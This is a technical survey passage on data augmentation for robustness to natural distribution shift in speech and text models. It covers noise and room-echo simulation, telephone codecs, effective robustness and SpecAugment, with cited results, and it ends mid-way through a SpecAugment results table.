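# Data augmentation for robustness to natural distribution shift in speech and text models

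## What shifts in speech and text, and what augmentation is supposed to do about it

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered copies of its examples as well as the originals. For example, an engineer might mix café noise into a clean recording, or replace a word in a sentence with a synonym, and keep the original transcript or category. Making these copies costs far less than collecting and labelling new data. Models tend to lose accuracy when the inputs they receive in use differ from their training data, and training on altered copies may prepare them for some of those differences.

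Researchers call the difference a distribution shift. The shift is natural when it arises in ordinary use, for example from a new microphone or a speaker from another region, rather than from inputs an attacker crafted to cause errors. Natural shifts affect both speech recognition, which turns a recording into text, and text classification, which assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as favourable or unfavourable reviews. The two tasks allow very different alterations, because an engineer can add any amount of noise to a waveform but has to change at least one whole character to edit a sentence.

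### Inputs, scores and test sets

Most speech recognisers start from a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency. OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses a typical recipe. It samples the audio 16,000 times a second and, every 10 milliseconds, measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching how the ear resolves pitch, and a logarithm compresses the range between loud and quiet. One second of speech becomes a grid of 80 rows and about 100 columns. Augmentation can act on the waveform before this step or on the grid after it.

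The usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript using the fewest possible edits and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words in the correct transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a person says "please move the meeting to Friday morning" and the speech recognizer outputs "please move a meeting Friday morning then". One word is wrong ("a" for "the"), one is missing ("to") and one is extra ("then"). That makes three errors against seven spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/7, or 43%. Because extra words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

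WER penalises harmless differences in spelling and format, and Radford and colleagues cut it by up to half on several datasets by standardising the text before scoring. Averaging WER over conditions can also hide large differences between them. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictation to eleven current recognisers and found that Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly equal WERs on speech in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%) but very different ones on whispered speech (34.7% and 8.8%). That test had only one speaker and sixteen whispered clips, but a second test with 107 speakers gave 25.0% and 2.1%.

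Researchers usually score text classifiers by accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, or by F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that are flagged.

Developers pretrain most current models for both tasks on large general datasets, then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a smaller labelled set for the specific task. During fine-tuning, a model can learn patterns that hold only in data from that set's source. These patterns improve its score on an in-distribution test, which uses held-back examples from the same source, but can cause errors on an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different source.

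Two models can score the same on one kind of test and very differently on the other. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier pretrained speech model, that had supervised training on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Both models had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. Across thirteen other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%.

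### Accent, channel, domain and register

Accent is the best documented of the shifts in speech. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English, and in each set compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap across recognisers ranged from 9 points (Irish against Southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented against mainstream US English). In several sets every speaker read the same text, so vocabulary cannot explain the gap in those sets. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Unscripted speech is harder still. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen recognisers on spontaneous speech from YouTube, and their WERs on Scottish English ranged from 24% to 54%.

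The channel is everything between the speaker's mouth and the stored signal: the room, the microphone, a telephone line, audio compression. *LOTUSDIS* (Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues, 2025) isolated its effect by recording the same Thai meetings on nine microphones at once. A standard Whisper model had a WER of 48.4% on the microphones on the table in front of each speaker and 125.5% on a device 10 metres away. Even the lower figure is high because the talk was casual and speakers often overlapped. Performance on clean, close recordings does little to predict such failures. In *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for distant speech, 24 recognisers all had WERs between 3.8% and 5.4% close to the microphone, and large differences between them appeared only at a distance. Its rooms are simulated, however, so it may overstate the robustness of recognisers trained on simulated rooms.

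Domain means subject matter and source. Tu and colleagues measured errors on lists of specialist English terms. Microsoft's Azure recogniser got 7.8% of the terms wrong in talk about the humanities and 28.6% in talk about artificial intelligence. The performance of text classifiers can drop more. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one detector of machine-written text dropped from an F1 of 96.9 on the benchmark that supplied its training data to 67.2 on another benchmark. Detectors trained on the second benchmark, which is more varied, scored between 78 and 83 on the first, about as well as on their own. The loss depends as much on what the training data covered as on how much the two collections differ.

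Register is the formality and style of language. The political-leaning classifiers in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) did well on the datasets they were trained on but lost at least 7% in accuracy on texts of an unfamiliar style or period. *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) offers a cleaner comparison because the subject and the question stay the same. Its classifiers learned to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews, using either short excerpts of about eleven words or word pieces or full reviews of about three hundred. A recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, was 90.7% accurate on the kind of review it was trained on and 71.9% accurate on the other kind.

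In practice these shifts occur together. A telephone conversation differs from an audiobook in both channel and register, so when wav2vec 2.0's error rate rises from 2.7% on LibriSpeech to 34.8% on recorded phone calls, we can't tell from those two figures which difference caused the increase. The shifts also compound. Metzger and colleagues measured an accent gap of about 10 points for some of the latest recognisers on simple scripted sentences and about 20 on unscripted speech. An augmentation usually addresses only one of these differences at a time.

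### Training on a neighbourhood of each example

Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss L over n examples, where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label:

empirical risk = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average treats the world as if it held exactly those n inputs. Vicinal risk minimisation, an idea that Olivier Chapelle and colleagues put forward in 2000, replaces each input with a cloud of nearby ones, described by a probability distribution Pᵢ:

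vicinal risk = (1/n) Σᵢ E[L(f(x′), yᵢ)], with x′ drawn from Pᵢ

Here E stands for the average over the cloud. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network, so the training program estimates it from one or a few altered copies. *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models* (Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues, 2021) works this out for speech. An augmentation recipe is a choice of Pᵢ. If the cloud is a bell curve centred on the original input and the label is held fixed, the recipe adds random noise to the training examples, as *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) points out.

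The formula helps only if the augmented examples represent the inputs the model will receive well. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) warns that badly chosen transformations can bias the risk estimate enough to outweigh the benefit of augmentation.

The vicinal risk pairs each altered example x′ with the original label yᵢ, so that label must still be correct for x′. This is often easy to ensure for speech. Mixing noise into a recording does not change which words the speaker said or when, so, as Oglic and colleagues note, the original labels can be reused without a new alignment. But if the noise is loud enough to drown out the consonants, the audio no longer supports the transcript. Preserving the label is harder for text. A rotated photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but Ng and colleagues observe that language offers few comparable operations that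 are sure to preserve meaning. Deleting "not" from a review, for example, can reverse its verdict. One remedy they tried is to relabel the altered text with a model trained on the original data.

The alteration must also resemble the shift the model will encounter. *Wav2Aug* (2026), a recent set of speech augmentations, pairs each operation with the variation it is meant to imitate: added noise for background sound, clipped peaks for an overloaded microphone, other voices mixed in for overlapping speakers, and a joint change of tempo and pitch for differences between speakers. Most of these variations belong to the channel, and none of the operations could train a recogniser to transcribe a medical term missing from its training transcripts.

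Augmentation evidently does not have to copy the target noise. Oglic and colleagues report that training on a range of recorded noises works well when the test conditions are roughly similar, but error rates rise severely in new ones, and no one can list every noise in advance. Their own method used only synthetic white noise and filters that remove bands of frequencies, and it performed almost as well as training on the same noise types that appeared in the test.

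*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) explains more exactly which differences between domains augmentation should randomise. A domain here is any separate source of data, even a single microphone. Some features that vary between domains predict the label everywhere, while others have no lasting connection with it. In the paper's audio example, a model identifies bird species from recordings by nine microphones. A microphone's hiss and volume setting are unrelated to species in general, but with only nine microphones they will match certain species by coincidence, and more recordings from the same microphones will not remove the coincidence. The insects in the background also differ between sites, but they help predict the species because they indicate the habitat. Generic alterations leave the coincidences in place, and randomising everything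 that varies between domains destroys the habitat clue, so the useful augmentation randomises only the hiss and volume. Gao and colleagues pasted bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and varied the sound levels, which raised the score on unseen microphones from a previous best of 31.8% to 37.8%. They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, this kind of augmentation lowers the expected error on new domains.

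### Simulating the shift, or just regularising

An augmentation can help on shifted data without imitating the shift at all. Regularisation is the general name for measures that stop a model from fitting its training set too closely, and random alteration is one of them. For a linear model with weights w and squared error, adding noise ε of mean zero and variance σ² to each input component gives

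E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

The extra term is L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights. It does not depend on rooms, accents or any other feature of the deployment.

The Thai meeting recordings illustrate the distinction. Tipaksorn and colleagues fine-tuned a Thai version of Whisper only on audio from the close table microphones, then tested it on all devices. They repeated this with two augmentations. One simulated distance using ventilation hum, background talk and recorded room echoes. The other was SpecAugment, which blanks out random frequency bands and time spans in the spectrogram.

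| Audio used for fine-tuning | WER, near (up to 1 m) | WER, far (2–10 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Close table microphones only | 20.8% | 79.5% |
| The same, with SpecAugment | 21.4% | 67.2% |
| The same, with simulated echo and noise | 20.2% | 65.4% |
| Real recordings from all microphones | 21.6% | 49.5% |

Simulating distance reduced far-field error by 14 points, and blanking out parts of the spectrogram reduced it by 12. Most of the gain from simulation was therefore available without any echo, but a test of simulation alone would probably have led researchers to credit its realism for the whole gain. The comparison is imperfect because distant microphones lose high frequencies, and blanking a frequency band somewhat resembles that loss. Training on real distant recordings reduced error by 30 points, though that model also had five times as much audio of the same conversations.

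### Effective robustness

A model may also do better on shifted data simply because it is better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to take this out of the comparison. They test many ordinary models both in and out of distribution and fit a curve β that predicts one accuracy from the other. For a model f,

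effective robustness = (out-of-distribution accuracy of f) − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

If models with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually score 60% out of distribution, a model with the same in-distribution accuracy that scores 66% out of distribution has 6 points of effective robustness.

The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) set out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*:

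logit(β(x)) = w·logit(x) + b

If w = 1 and b is set so that 80% in-distribution accuracy predicts 60% out of distribution, the line predicts 77% for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy. An augmentation that raised a model's in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 90% and its out-of-distribution accuracy from 60% to 77% would therefore add no effective robustness. The 17-point gain out of distribution is still worth having, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy an intervention produces. They say a useful intervention should improve both measures, because a model can rise above the line just by getting worse on the original test.

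Effective robustness does not show whether an augmentation simulated the shift. In the Thai experiment, SpecAugment reduced far-field errors while near-field errors rose slightly, so it would probably count as improving effective robustness even though it does not simulate distance. Only a comparison with an unrelated augmentation can show whether a gain depends on simulating the shift.

The measure is also less reliable for comparing models trained on different data. Shi and colleagues showed with image classifiers that the choice of in-distribution test can reverse the ranking, because each group of models looked more robust when the test matched the other group's training data. They propose predicting out-of-distribution accuracy from several in-distribution tests at once, one for each training source. The same problem affects comparisons of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. LibriSpeech is in-distribution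 for wav2vec 2.0 but out-of-distribution for Whisper, whose developers used none of LibriSpeech's training recordings, so equal scores on it understate Whisper's general accuracy. Whisper does have lower error on the other thirteen test sets, but part of its apparent extra robustness may be ordinary accuracy that LibriSpeech doesn't measure.

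## Training speech recognisers on simulated noise and room echo

Changes in the channel are the easiest natural shifts in speech to simulate, because physics describes fairly exactly how noise and echo combine with a voice. The idea of training on many conditions at once predates the simulations. In 1987 Richard Lippmann and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory introduced multi-style training to improve recognition of people who speak under stress or in loud noise, such as pilots. Speakers recorded each training word in five styles (normal, fast, clear, loud and with the pitch of a question) instead of five times in a normal voice. The average error rate fell by more than half across normal speech and six conditions missing from the training data. Errors fell even on normal speech, because people's voices vary from one day to the next.

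All of that speech was real, but re-recording a large training set in hundreds of rooms would cost far too much. Later researchers instead took existing recordings made with a close microphone and computed what a distant one would have picked up.

### From a close recording to a distant one

Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, set out a recipe that later studies reused. A microphone across the room receives the speaker's voice with its echo, noises from particular spots with their own echoes, and a background hum from every direction:

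xᵣ[t] = x[t] ∗ hₛ[t] + Σᵢ nᵢ[t] ∗ hᵢ[t] + d[t]

Here x is the close recording, nᵢ is a point-source noise such as a slamming door, d is the background hum and xᵣ is the simulated distant recording. Each h is a room impulse response, the sound a room returns after a single click. It depends on where the source and the microphone are, so the speaker and each noise need different responses. The sign ∗ stands for convolution:

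(x ∗ h)[t] = Σₖ h[k] · x[t − k]

Each sample of the result is a weighted sum of the current sound and earlier sound, which is how an echo reaches the microphone. For every recording, the program works through these steps:

1. It picks a room at random, then an impulse response for one speaker position in that room.
2. It convolves the speech with that response.
3. It picks some point-source noises, more of them for longer recordings, and convolves each with its own response from the same room. It scales each noise to a randomly chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and adds it to the speech.
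4. If a recording of the room's background noise exists, it may add that too, at another random SNR.

The signal-to-noise ratio is 20, 15, 10, 5 or 0 dB, each with equal probability. The point-source noises come from MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise. Brief foreground sounds start at a random moment, and background sounds repeat until they fill the recording.

Scaling the noise takes one line of arithmetic. If Pₛ and Pₙ are the average squared sample values of the speech and the noise, the program multiplies the noise by a gain k, which *Listen, Pause, and Reason* (2026) gives as

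k = √( Pₛ / (Pₙ · 10^(SNR/10)) )

Suppose the speech has a level (root mean square) of 0.1, the noise has a level of 0.05, and the target SNR is 5 dB. Then Pₛ = 0.01, Pₙ = 0.0025 and 10^0.5 ≈ 3.16, so k = √(0.01 / 0.0079) ≈ 1.12. The noise has to become slightly louder because it started 6 dB below the speech. A target of 0 dB would double the noise level, and a target of 20 dB would cut it to a fifth. Because Pₛ is an average over the whole recording, including pauses, the stated SNR can understate how far the speech is above the noise while the speaker is talking. If the speaker is silent half the time, the stated SNR is 3 dB too low for the parts with speech.

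### Computing a room's echo with mirror images

To measure a real impulse response, someone has to set up a loudspeaker and microphones in the room and play test signals. Ko and colleagues found 325 measured responses in three public collections and computed another 60,000 with the technique in *Image method for efficiently simulating small-room acoustics*. Allen and Berkley published this technique in 1979 for experiments on how people perceive echo.

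The image method treats walls as mirrors. Sound that bounces off a wall travels as far as if it had come straight from a mirror image of the speaker behind that wall. The images have images of their own in the other walls, which account for sound that bounces several times. Kim, Variani and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator*, write the impulse response as a sum over all these sources:

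h[n] = Σᵥ (r^gᵥ / dᵥ) · δ[n − ⌈dᵥ · fₛ / c⌉]

Source v is dᵥ metres from the microphone, and its sound has bounced gᵥ times. Each bounce multiplies the sound by the wall's reflection coefficient r, a number between 0 and 1. The speed of sound c is 343 metres a second, and fₛ is the number of samples a second. The symbol δ marks a single click at the moment the sound arrives, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round that moment up to a whole sample.

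For example, suppose a speaker and a microphone are 2 metres apart and both are 1.5 metres from a wall with r = 0.8. The direct sound arrives after 5.8 milliseconds with strength 1/2 = 0.5. The speaker's mirror image is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 metres from the microphone, so its sound arrives after 10.5 milliseconds with strength 0.8/3.6 ≈ 0.22. Google's simulator adds up 4,913 such sources for each response.

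Allen and Berkley modelled the room as an empty box whose walls reflect the same share of sound at every angle and frequency. They acknowledged that this is an approximation and that the solution is exact only for perfectly rigid walls. The number of images grows with roughly the cube of the echo's length. Their program needed 585 images for a 64-millisecond response and 37,500 for a 256-millisecond one.

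### Results on real distant speech

Ko and colleagues tested the recipe on ASpIRE, a 2015 challenge from the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Its test recordings come from distant microphones in conditions unlike the training data. They trained on 300 hours of telephone calls, which they tripled to 900 by changing the speed. They also tested every model on ordinary telephone speech, where the microphone is close to the mouth.

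| Training data | WER, ASpIRE (distant) | WER, telephone (close) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Simulated echo only | 39.3% | 16.4% |
| Clean + simulated echo | 40.4% | 14.9% |
| Clean + measured echo | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| Clean + simulated echo + point-source noise | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Clean + measured echo + point-source noise | 34.7% | 15.1% |

Training on simulated echo cut error by 16 percentage points, and adding point-source noise cut it by another 5.5, for a total relative reduction of 38%. Measured room responses gave an error 1.8 points lower than simulated ones without the added noise, but only 0.2 points lower with it. The size of the simulated rooms mattered little. Error was 39.4% for rooms with floors 1 to 10 metres on a side and 41.3% for rooms with floors 30 to 50 metres on a side, which is larger than almost any real office.

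Training on echo alone raised the error on close speech by a point. Adding clean recordings to the training data brought that error slightly below that of the clean model, and raised the error on distant speech by only about a point. The models trained on mixed data had twice as many hours of speech but made half as many passes through them, so extra training time does not explain the result. The small gain on close speech looks like regularisation, since those calls contain little room echo.

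More speech helped about as much as simulation did. Using about 1,700 hours of telephone speech, Ko and colleagues got a word error rate of 40.9% on ASpIRE with clean training and 27.0% with simulated echo and noise. The extra recordings may not explain all of the drop from 56.3% to 40.9%, because the larger system also had a different language model (the part that predicts likely word sequences). Simulation still lowered the error rate by 14 points with over five times as much original speech.

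The ASpIRE figures call for caution because, for an earlier system from some of the same researchers, good results on one collection of distant recordings evidently did not guarantee good results on the next. In *JHU ASpIRE System* (2015), Peddinti, Chen and colleagues used measured responses and recorded room noise to cut the error on the same development recordings from 47.6% to 31.7%. Adding speed changes brought no further improvement. The version they entered in the challenge had a WER of 27.7% on a second development set and 44.3% on the final evaluation set.

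### Google Home and the length of the echo

Before Google released the Google Home smart speaker, it had no recordings of users speaking to the device. *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms* (Kim, Misra and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company simulated training data from 18,000 hours of fairly clean speech. The simulator drew from three million room configurations, with rooms 3 to 10 metres wide, up to three noise sources and signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 30 dB. Reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, ranged from 0 to 0.9 seconds. The researchers deliberately chose wide ranges and spent little effort tuning them. On each pass through the data, the simulator placed every utterance in a new room.

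The test used voice searches rerecorded on three real devices in a room resembling a living room. Training on simulated noise and echo reduced the word error rate on the first device from 50.1% to 22.0%. On the other two, it fell from 48.7% and 56.3% to about 22%. The error rate on the original recordings stayed at 12.0%.

In their follow-up, Kim, Variani and colleagues examined which parts of the simulation mattered. On the third device, a model trained without any simulation had an error rate of 54.9%. Training on one fixed simulated version of each utterance lowered this to 23.4%, and generating a new version on each pass lowered it to 22.3%, so most of the benefit did not require new versions. They also shortened the echoes by cutting off the end of each impulse response once its power had dropped a set amount below the peak. Cutting at 20 dB below the peak barely changed the error rate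 (22.9%), but cutting at 10 dB raised it to 26.5% and at 5 dB to 36.7%.

These figures help separate the effect of simulation from that of regularisation. The model with the shortest echoes was still trained on varied noise and altered audio throughout, and it improved by 18 points. The other 14 points came only with longer echoes. If random alteration explained the whole gain, echo length would have made little difference.

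### More accurate rooms

The end of an echo is also the part that the image method reproduces worst. Reflections arriving within about 50 milliseconds of the direct sound are fairly harmless to a recogniser. Tang, Hsu and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* that these early reflections mostly rescale the energy in a spectrogram column. Late reverberation carries energy from earlier sounds into later columns, so the end of a loud vowel can cover the consonant after it.

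In real rooms, uneven surfaces scatter sound in all directions, and the late reflections merge into a dense tail. The image method models only mirror-like reflections. When Ko and colleagues simulated a measured room from its description, the simulated response lacked most of that tail.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation*, replaced the image method with random ray tracing. Their program sends rays from the source, scatters part of the energy at each surface and records what reaches the microphone. They trained Chinese recognisers on 1,500 hours of speech and tested them on 2,000 real distant utterances from five rooms. Recognisers trained on clean speech got 31.2% of characters correct, compared with 60.0% for the image method with added noise and 61.5% for ray tracing with the same kinds of noise. The cruder image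 method therefore achieved about 95% of the improvement seen with ray tracing. Ray tracing helped more in detecting a wake phrase, where it reduced the error rate from 1.48% to 1.17%.

Measured responses can have a much larger advantage over simulated ones when they come from the room where people will use the recogniser. In an apartment fitted with microphones, Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo (2017), in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, trained one recogniser with a response measured there and another with an image-method response. The simulation used the living room's true dimensions and reverberation time, and modelled how a mouth directs sound forwards. On real speech from the apartment, the recogniser trained with the measured response had a WER of 12.0%, compared with 16.3% for the one trained with the simulated response. With only four speakers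 the exact gap is uncertain, but it is far larger than the 0.2 points that Ko and colleagues found after adding noise. Their measured responses came from general collections rather than the room of use, and loud point-source noise may also have hidden the finer differences between echoes.

*Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement* (2026) uses accurate room simulations to train a network, but the network cleans up noisy audio rather than transcribing it.

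### What the simulated rooms leave out

Training on simulated echo helps more with simulated echo than with real distant speech. Tang, Hsu and colleagues used the AMI corpus, about 100 hours of meetings recorded simultaneously with headsets and distant microphones. They trained one model on the headset recordings alone and another on those recordings plus copies with echo simulated by the image method. They added no noise. The extra copies cut the error on artificially echoing speech from 59.3% to 43.7%, but on real distant speech only from 70.3% to 63.3%. A model trained on both headset and real distant recordings reached 45.3% on real distant speech, so simulation closed 7 points of a 25-point gap. The copies also raised the error on headset speech from 27.4% to 28.7%, so keeping clean recordings in the training data does not always prevent a loss of accuracy on clean speech.

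The researchers suspected that echo was not the main cause of the gap. They trained a second network to remove echo, and it worked on simulated echo but left the error on real distant speech almost unchanged (70.0%). They suggested loudness as one other possible cause. Peddinti and colleagues had already found that the WER of their ASpIRE recogniser fell from 38.3% to 30.8% when they matched the volume of the recordings to the training data. Randomly changing the volume during training achieved most of that improvement, with a WER of 33.3%.

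Simulated data can still help when real distant recordings are available. Ko and colleagues trained an AMI recogniser on real distant speech, and adding headset speech with simulated echo and noise to the training data reduced the error from 45.2% to 42.6%.

Overlapping talkers are harder to simulate usefully. On Google's third device, simulated training cut WER with other people talking from 79.0% to 44.8%, but that was still about twice the 22.1% in ordinary conditions. Unlike a fan, a second speaker produces the same kinds of sounds as the first. Mixing in another voice also makes it less certain that the original transcript is still the right label, because at 0 dB the two talkers are equally loud and the transcript covers only one of them.

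People also raise their voices and often pronounce words more clearly when it is noisy, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect. Adding noise to a recording from a quiet room does not reproduce this change in the voice. Lippmann's group captured it by playing noise through the talkers' earphones, so that little noise reached the microphone. They considered it the main reason recognisers failed in noise when the microphone was shielded and close to the mouth. Speech recorded this way was among the kinds that gained most from multi-style training. The training set contained none of it, but did include loud and clear speech, which is similar. Google's device tests could not reveal such a problem because they reused existing voice searches, whose speakers were not reacting to the noise.

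### Telephone bands and codecs

The channel includes the transmission line as well as distance. A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, while audio sampled 16,000 times a second can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Much of the energy that distinguishes "s" from "f" is therefore missing from a phone call. To simulate the line, an engineer filters out frequencies outside the telephone band.

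Compression adds a different kind of damage, which the engineer reproduces by encoding the audio with the real method and decoding it again. One method common in telephony, μ-law, first rescales each sample x between −1 and 1:

F(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

It then rounds the result to one of 256 levels. The logarithm assigns more of the levels to quiet sounds, so a sample at 1% of full scale maps to 23% of the output range. The decoder reverses the formula but cannot undo the rounding, which leaves a faint noise that rises and falls with the voice.

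A recogniser that IBM released in 2026 combines these steps with noise and echo. Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues (2026) describe its training in *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model*. They first trained it on about 60,000 hours of speech, with added noise and SpecAugment from the start. In a final stage, they paired each utterance with a copy that had a 25% chance of added noise from MUSAN, a 50% chance of echo, a 30% chance of a band filter, and a 15% chance of compression or coarser rounding. These choices were independent, so about 22% of the copies received none of the four distortions. The signal-to-noise ratio could be as low as −5 dB, at which the noise has about three times the power of the speech. The compression codecs included μ-law, its European counterpart A-law, the GSM mobile standard, and ADPCM, which stores differences between samples.

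To protect performance on clean speech, the researchers drew half of the training loss from the clean copies and half from the distorted ones, and made the finished model a weighted average of the parameters before (60%) and after (40%) this stage.

Average WER across seven public test sets fell from 5.75% to 5.72%. WER on meeting speech fell from 8.51% to 8.32%, while results on two other sets got slightly worse. This comparison probably understates the whole recipe's effect, since the starting model had already been trained on noise and the test sets were not designed to test distant speech. The model also ranks in the top ten on the distant-speech benchmark FFASR, but Kingsbury and colleagues give no score from before the final stage, and the benchmark itself uses simulated rooms. They also did not test filters or codecs separately. A major developer therefore considers telephone simulation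 worth including, but these results do not show how many errors it prevents on real calls.

### Noise and echo in other recent recognisers

Noise from MUSAN is still commonly used, usually at moderate levels. *HuBERT-VIC* (2025) adds it at 5 to 10 dB while pretraining a speech model on 960 hours of audiobooks, then fine-tunes on clean speech. Its test noise also comes from MUSAN, at 0 to 15 dB, so the tests measure robustness to familiar kinds of noise more than to new ones.

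Simulated echo helps less consistently in tests without distant speech. *DASH* (2026) trains a recogniser to form similar internal representations of a clean recording and an altered copy. Of the alterations compared, SpecAugment with MUSAN noise worked best on the harder LibriSpeech audiobooks, and adding room echo made performance slightly worse. The researchers suggest that too much corruption blurs the sounds that distinguish words. Learning to handle echo is of little use for audiobooks, so the result is better evidence of the harm an unneeded augmentation can do than of how useful echo would be for speech in a meeting room.

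The largest gain in this recent group was on a smaller training set. *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) adapted a small Whisper model to Pashto with 113 hours of recordings. Speed changes and added noise together reduced WER from 34.4% to 27.1% with all other settings equal. However, the unaugmented model reached 28.6% under different training settings, including a higher learning rate, only 1.5 points behind the augmented model. Training and test recordings came from the same collection, and the paper attributes the gain to less overfitting to the 866 speakers in it.

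More training on noise could still help. On 500 echoing recordings in *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), a recogniser had a WER of 8.0%. Adding white noise at 10 to 15 dB, which is milder than much of the noise in these training recipes, raised it to 31.0%.

The type of noise can matter as well as the amount. *SimClass* (2025) used a game engine to simulate classroom noise and mixed it into speech for fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0. On real classroom recordings, this worked significantly better than mixing in a general recording of adults chattering. Fine-tuning on real classroom speech worked better still when the test recordings came from the same collection. The advantage of simulated classroom noise over general chatter is in tension with the finding by Oglic and colleagues that white noise and simple filters nearly matched training on the test noises, although children talking over a teacher sound less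 like white noise than most backgrounds do.

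## Masking parts of the spectrogram with SpecAugment

SpecAugment, which a Google team published in 2019, randomly blanks out parts of the spectrogram. It did nearly as well as simulated distance on the Thai meeting recordings. Unlike simulating noise and echo, it doesn't require a library of recordings or a guess about where people will use the recogniser. Its success could mean that masking prepares a recogniser for damaged audio, or only that masking acts as a regulariser.

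### One warp and two masks

Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, treat the spectrogram as an image with τ columns (time steps) and ν rows (frequency channels). They alter it in three ways:

- Time warping picks a column w₀ at random and moves it left or right by w columns, where w is at most W. This stretches the audio on one side of the column and squeezes it on the other, so the total length stays the same.
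- Frequency masking picks a height f between 0 and F and a random starting row, then blanks f neighbouring rows for the whole recording.
- Time masking picks a width t between 0 and T and a random starting column, then blanks t neighbouring columns completely. A further setting, p, can limit t to a share of the recording's length.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, writes the warp as a rule that moves column t to column φ(t):

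φ(t) = t · (w₀ + w) / w₀, if t ≤ w₀

φ(t) = ((τ − 1 − w₀ − w) · t + (τ − 1) · w) / (τ − 1 − w₀), if t > w₀

SpecAugment sets the masked cells to zero. The spectrogram has already been shifted to have an average of zero, so a masked stripe has average energy and is not silent.

The original team set the parameters by hand and gave each combination a name:

| Policy | Largest warp W | Frequency masks | Time masks | Cap on a time mask |
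|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech basic | 80 columns | one, up to 27 rows | one, up to 100 columns | none |
| LibriSpeech double | 80 columns | two, up to 27 rows | two, up to 100 columns | none |
| Switchboard mild | 40 columns | two, up to 15 rows | two, up to 70 columns | a fifth of the recording |
| Switchboard strong | 40 columns | two, up to 27 rows | two, up to 70 columns | a fifth of the recording |

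For example, the program might apply the basic LibriSpeech policy to a 10-second recording whose spectrogram has 80 rows and 1,000 columns of 10 milliseconds each. If it moves column 400 to the right by 40, the first 4 seconds stretch to 4.4 and the remaining 6 shrink to 5.6. If it then draws a frequency mask of 20 rows and a time mask of 60 columns, together they hide 1 − (60/80 × 940/1,000) = 29.5% of the grid. The largest possible masks, 27 rows and 100 columns, would hide 40%, and the average draw hides about 21%.

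Ibaraki and Chiang (2026), in *Error Rate is Not Enough*, write that the point of masking is to keep a model from relying on any single local feature and push it to use longer context. A one-second mask, for example, can cover two or three words that are still in the transcript. The recogniser can then recover those words only from the surrounding speech, which a one-word spoken command does not have.

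### Results on audiobooks and telephone calls

Park's team tested the policies on Listen, Attend and Spell, a recogniser in which one network encodes the audio and another generates the transcript piece by piece. They trained it on either 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks or 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. LibriSpeech has a "clean" test set and an "other" test set, which contains the speakers whose speech is harder to recognise. The telephone test also has two parts. One resembles the training calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and the other comes from CallHome, a set of calls mostly between relatives and friends.

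None of these results uses a separate language model:

| Test set | Published WER, without and with SpecAugment | Same network and training schedule |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 4.1% → 2.8% | 4.3% → 3.2% |
| LibriSpeech other | 12.5% → 6.8% | 12.9% → 7.7% |
| Switchboard | 11.2% → 7.2% | 11.2% → 8.5% |
| CallHome | 21.6% → 14.6% | 21.6% → 16.1% |

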